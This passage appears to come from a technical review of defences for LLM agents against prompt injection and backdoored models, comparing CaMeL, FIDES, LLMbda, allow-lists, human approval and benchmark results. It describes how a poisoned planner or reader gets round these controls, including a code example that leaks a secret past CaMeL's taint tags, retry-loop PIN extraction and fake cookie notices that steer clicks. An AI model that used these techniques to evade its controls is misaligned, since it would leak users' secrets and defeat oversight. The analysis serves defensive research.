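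Nikolaou and colleagues therefore say only that CaMeL's policies can block some unsafe actions when the plan is corrupt. Garby and colleagues make the stronger claim that, in LLMbda, even a fully compromised model can do only what the trusted tools and their checks allow, provided the plan contains no endorsements. This limits a poisoned planner, but much less so if one of the tools can run any shell command. Once the attacker's program is running, it can read files directly, and the interpreter no longer tracks where the data goes. A poisoned planner could also endorse untrusted data freely unless the software restricts endorsement.

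Because the plan is an explicit program, software can check it before it runs. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a model of its possible paths and tests them against rules, such as one requiring the agent to get approval before cutting a computer off from the network. A rule against running downloaded programs would catch the file-path attack, but only if someone thought of the rule in advance and the plan showed what the command does.

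### If the reader is poisoned

A reader with a backdoor could return false values whenever a trigger appears in the text. But it couldn't add an action to the plan, and the interpreter would still tag its answers as untrusted. In the email example, a poisoned reader might return the attacker's address, but the policy would block sending the report there.

Many false values don't break any policy. The reader could change the date of a meeting or leave a warning out of a summary. If the user asked the agent to pay an invoice and the policy allows payment details from invoices, the reader could also change the account number.

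The closest experiment, in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), used an unpoisoned reader. Attackers planted false data that was formatted like genuine fields and contained no instructions. On AgentDojo, CaMeL without policies reduced attack success from 49.1% to 25.0%. The remaining attacks worked because the reader extracted the wrong values. A poisoned reader might be worse, since attackers wouldn't need to imitate genuine fields so carefully to make it produce a false value.

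Restricting the reader's answers limits the damage. If the reader must choose one of n categories, an attacker who controls it completely gains at most log₂ n bits of influence over each answer. That is three bits for eight categories, far less than free text would allow. Even one bit can matter if it decides whether the agent treats an email as safe.

### Leaks that the tags miss

Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to get past CaMeL's tags. Suppose a program tries to reveal whether a bank balance is above some threshold by sending an email only if it is. CaMeL blocks this, because a secret determined whether the email would be sent. But the program can pass the information through an extra variable, as in this simplified version of an example from the 1970s:

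```
a = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: a = False
if a: rich = False
if rich: send_email("attacker", "rich")
```

If the balance is high, the third line sets `a` to false and tags it as secret. The fourth line then leaves `rich` true, with its public tag. The email goes out, although it reveals that the balance is high. If the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. CaMeL misses the leak because it updates a variable's tag only on the branch that runs.

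The other leak uses CaMeL's retry loop. A policy stops a program or lets it continue, and that outcome can depend on a secret. One outcome reveals little, but the loop runs outside the interpreter and can start new programs, each testing a different yes-or-no condition on the secret. Fourteen outcomes are enough to identify a four-digit PIN.

An uncompromised planner is unlikely to write programs like these, but a poisoned one might, so a flaw that seems theoretical under CaMeL's usual assumptions matters more when attackers may have influenced the training data. LLMbda blocks the first kind of leak and keeps the retry loop inside the tracked program. Randori tests its code on an artificial copy of its environment until the code works, and only then runs it on real data.

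Error reports can also leak data. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker who sees refused requests and their arguments can learn about private notes that influenced those requests. In the paper's model, seeing only the name of the refused tool reveals nothing. Developers should therefore be careful about who can read an agent's logs.

### FIDES and the spread of labels

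CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, whereas FIDES calls its planner again after each step and hides untrusted tool output from it. *SPA* (2026) explains that FIDES keeps two labels for everything the planner has seen, one for secrecy and one for trustworthiness. Secret data should not flow to people without permission to see it, and untrusted data should not influence actions that need trusted input.

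FIDES has the same problem with a poisoned planner. If the planner has read only the user's request, FIDES treats the planner's context as trusted, even if the request contains a trigger.

Combining labels can also make a system too strict. If a model reads ten documents and one is untrusted, everything it writes may get the untrusted label, including a sentence based only on the other nine. *Sightline* (2026) reduces this "label creep" by estimating which inputs influenced an output. In recorded runs of a Qwen3-8B agent under attack, it removed half of the label creep, and a rule like FIDES's, which blocks actions with an untrusted label, still stopped all 34 of the attacker's tool calls.

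That is a good result, but with only 34 calls the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%. The method also missed real influence in 3.9% of episodes. Replacing a strict rule with an estimate makes the method more useful, but it also means the guarantee no longer holds in every case.

Writing policies also takes work. More detailed rules for each tool can allow safe actions that a simple label would block, but *SPA* notes that the guarantee then depends on every rule being correct and complete. A company that adds a tool has to decide which of the tool's arguments are sensitive and who may receive its output.

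### Limiting the actions themselves

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An assistant that summarises email doesn't need permission to delete it. An allow-list names the permitted actions or destinations and blocks everything else. A sandbox runs programs with restricted access to files and the network.

These limits also apply to a poisoned planner. An allow-list of download sites would stop the file-path attack unless the attacker could put the program on a permitted site. A sandbox without passwords or private files would reduce the damage if the program ran anyway.

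The lists are useful only if they are detailed enough. An agent that can run Python can do most of what an attacker could want, regardless of the other entries, but blocking Python would make many coding tasks impossible. The limits also can't prevent harm within the permitted task, such as a wrong payment by an agent whose job is to make payments.

Human approval can cover some actions that are hard to describe in rules, but people tire of checking. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that users may review every tool call at first, then switch to automatic approval once the agent seems reliable. A reviewer would find the file-path attack particularly hard to catch if the user had asked for a setup script.

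*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) models this fatigue, along with attackers who flood the reviewer with requests, and studies a fixed budget of approvals as a remedy. To see why a budget could help, suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests. An attacker who can submit 50 has a 92% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the mistakes are independent. With a budget of five, the chance is 23%. The budget would also interrupt legitimate tasks that need more approvals.

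### When outside controls made no difference

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on external enforcement. It is a benchmark of 40 software tasks in which the agent writes one shell command at a time and the attacker hides instructions in files, program output and similar places.

Nguyen and colleagues adapted two external defences to this setting. The first, Progent, checks each command against an allow-list based on the user's task. The second applies a fixed policy derived from the trusted request, an idea from CaMeL, to commands that could have sensitive effects. The researchers tested each defence on 200 combinations of task and attack per model. The table shows attack success rates.

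| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style policy | Progent adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Neither defence clearly reduced attack success on any model, and the only clear increase was for Claude with Progent. The Progent adaptation also made the agents much less useful, with Gemini's completion rate falling from 71.5% to 25.5%.

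Meta-SecAlign, the trained defence described earlier, did much better. Compared with the original Llama models, it cut attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% at 8 billion parameters and from 29.6% to 7.8% at 70 billion. In a separate test on an especially vulnerable set of tasks, a simple prompt telling models to follow only the user's instruction, repeated after every observation, reduced average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%.

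Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion about external defences to these shell-level adaptations, and the design of the CaMeL-style version supports that caution. It had no interpreter and no separate reader, so the model that chose the commands still read the injections. It therefore lacked the part of CaMeL that stopped most attacks in the banking tests.

A policy on data flow also had little to catch in this test, because none of the 20 attacks tried to steal data. Many instead called for changes inside the project, such as loosening file permissions or choosing an outdated version of a package. A coding agent often has to edit the same files for legitimate reasons, so it would be hard to separate malicious edits from legitimate ones with a rule about which files the agent may change.

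The scoring may also favour the trained defence. A judge model counted an attack as successful if the injection influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and the matching guide for human reviewers counted unsuccessful attempts too. An attack could therefore count as successful even if the policy blocked the command. Training changes what the model tries to do, and the score reflects that better than it reflects prevented damage.

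These points weaken the result as evidence against CaMeL, but it is still a useful warning for developers of coding agents who might add a filter to an existing shell instead of redesigning the agent. The filter achieved very little in this test.

### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

A planner can't write a complete program for "follow the steps on this wiki page", because the steps are in text it isn't allowed to read. The software can stop the agent, ask the user, or let the page influence the actions, which weakens the guarantee.

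Agents that operate a computer through screenshots face this problem constantly, since they normally look at the screen before deciding where to click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL by having the planner write branches in advance for many possible screens. The reader describes the current screen, and the interpreter picks the matching branch. An average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks.

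The split agent reportedly kept up to 57% of the performance of an undefended frontier model. This was measured on 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the split, with five attempts allowed at each. On the first attempt, the split agent solved 28%. The 57% figure is realistic only if something can recognise the successful attempt and the failed attempts do no harm.

Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES, which completed a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, because it calls the planner with the full history at every step. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many.

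Policies are hard to write for this kind of agent. Software can check the recipient of an email, but a click at a certain position might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. The researchers left policies out and showed how an attacker could use false information from the reader. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan told the agent to find and close cookie notices, so the agent followed the plan, clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website.

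Checking the advertisement against the page's underlying code stopped a simple version of this attack but not a more elaborate one. A second model also struggled to tell the fake notice from real ones without blocking legitimate clicks. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which the user asks for an upvote on one post and a forum notice tries to make the reader return the position of the downvote button on another. A poisoned reader could return false positions without a convincing notice.

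### The case for both layers

External enforcement and a trained hierarchy fail in different situations, so each can limit the other's failures. Suppose an agent has no policies and faces attacks like those in the banking tests. The split blocks the two-thirds that need a new action. If hierarchy training stopped nine in ten of the rest, about 3% of all attacks would succeed. An attacker with a trigger that always defeated the training could succeed in at most about 33% of attacks, compared with 100% without the split. These limits are illustrative and assume that the plans don't contain a loop like the one in the file task. CaMeL's measured attack success rates were much lower.

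A trained model could be especially useful as the reader because it might ignore instructions to return a particular value, but nobody appears to have measured how much this would help. The training may do little against false data that contains no instruction. In the data injection experiments, the detector Llama Prompt Guard 2 recognised 34.9% of ordinary injections and none of the 108 false-data attacks.

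The planner should be checked most carefully because, unlike the reader, it can write new actions if it is poisoned. Foerster and colleagues suggest using a hosted commercial model as the planner and an open model on the user's own machine as the reader, mainly for privacy. This would also keep a downloaded model of uncertain origin away from the tools. Using models from different developers makes it less likely that one poisoned fine-tuning set affects both, although both may have learned from the same web pages.

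Training matters most where rules can't separate good actions from bad ones, as with many of the file changes in *INFUSE*. For actions that are easy to define and hard to undo, such as sending money to a new account or running a downloaded program, developers can set a limit that applies even if the model has a backdoor.
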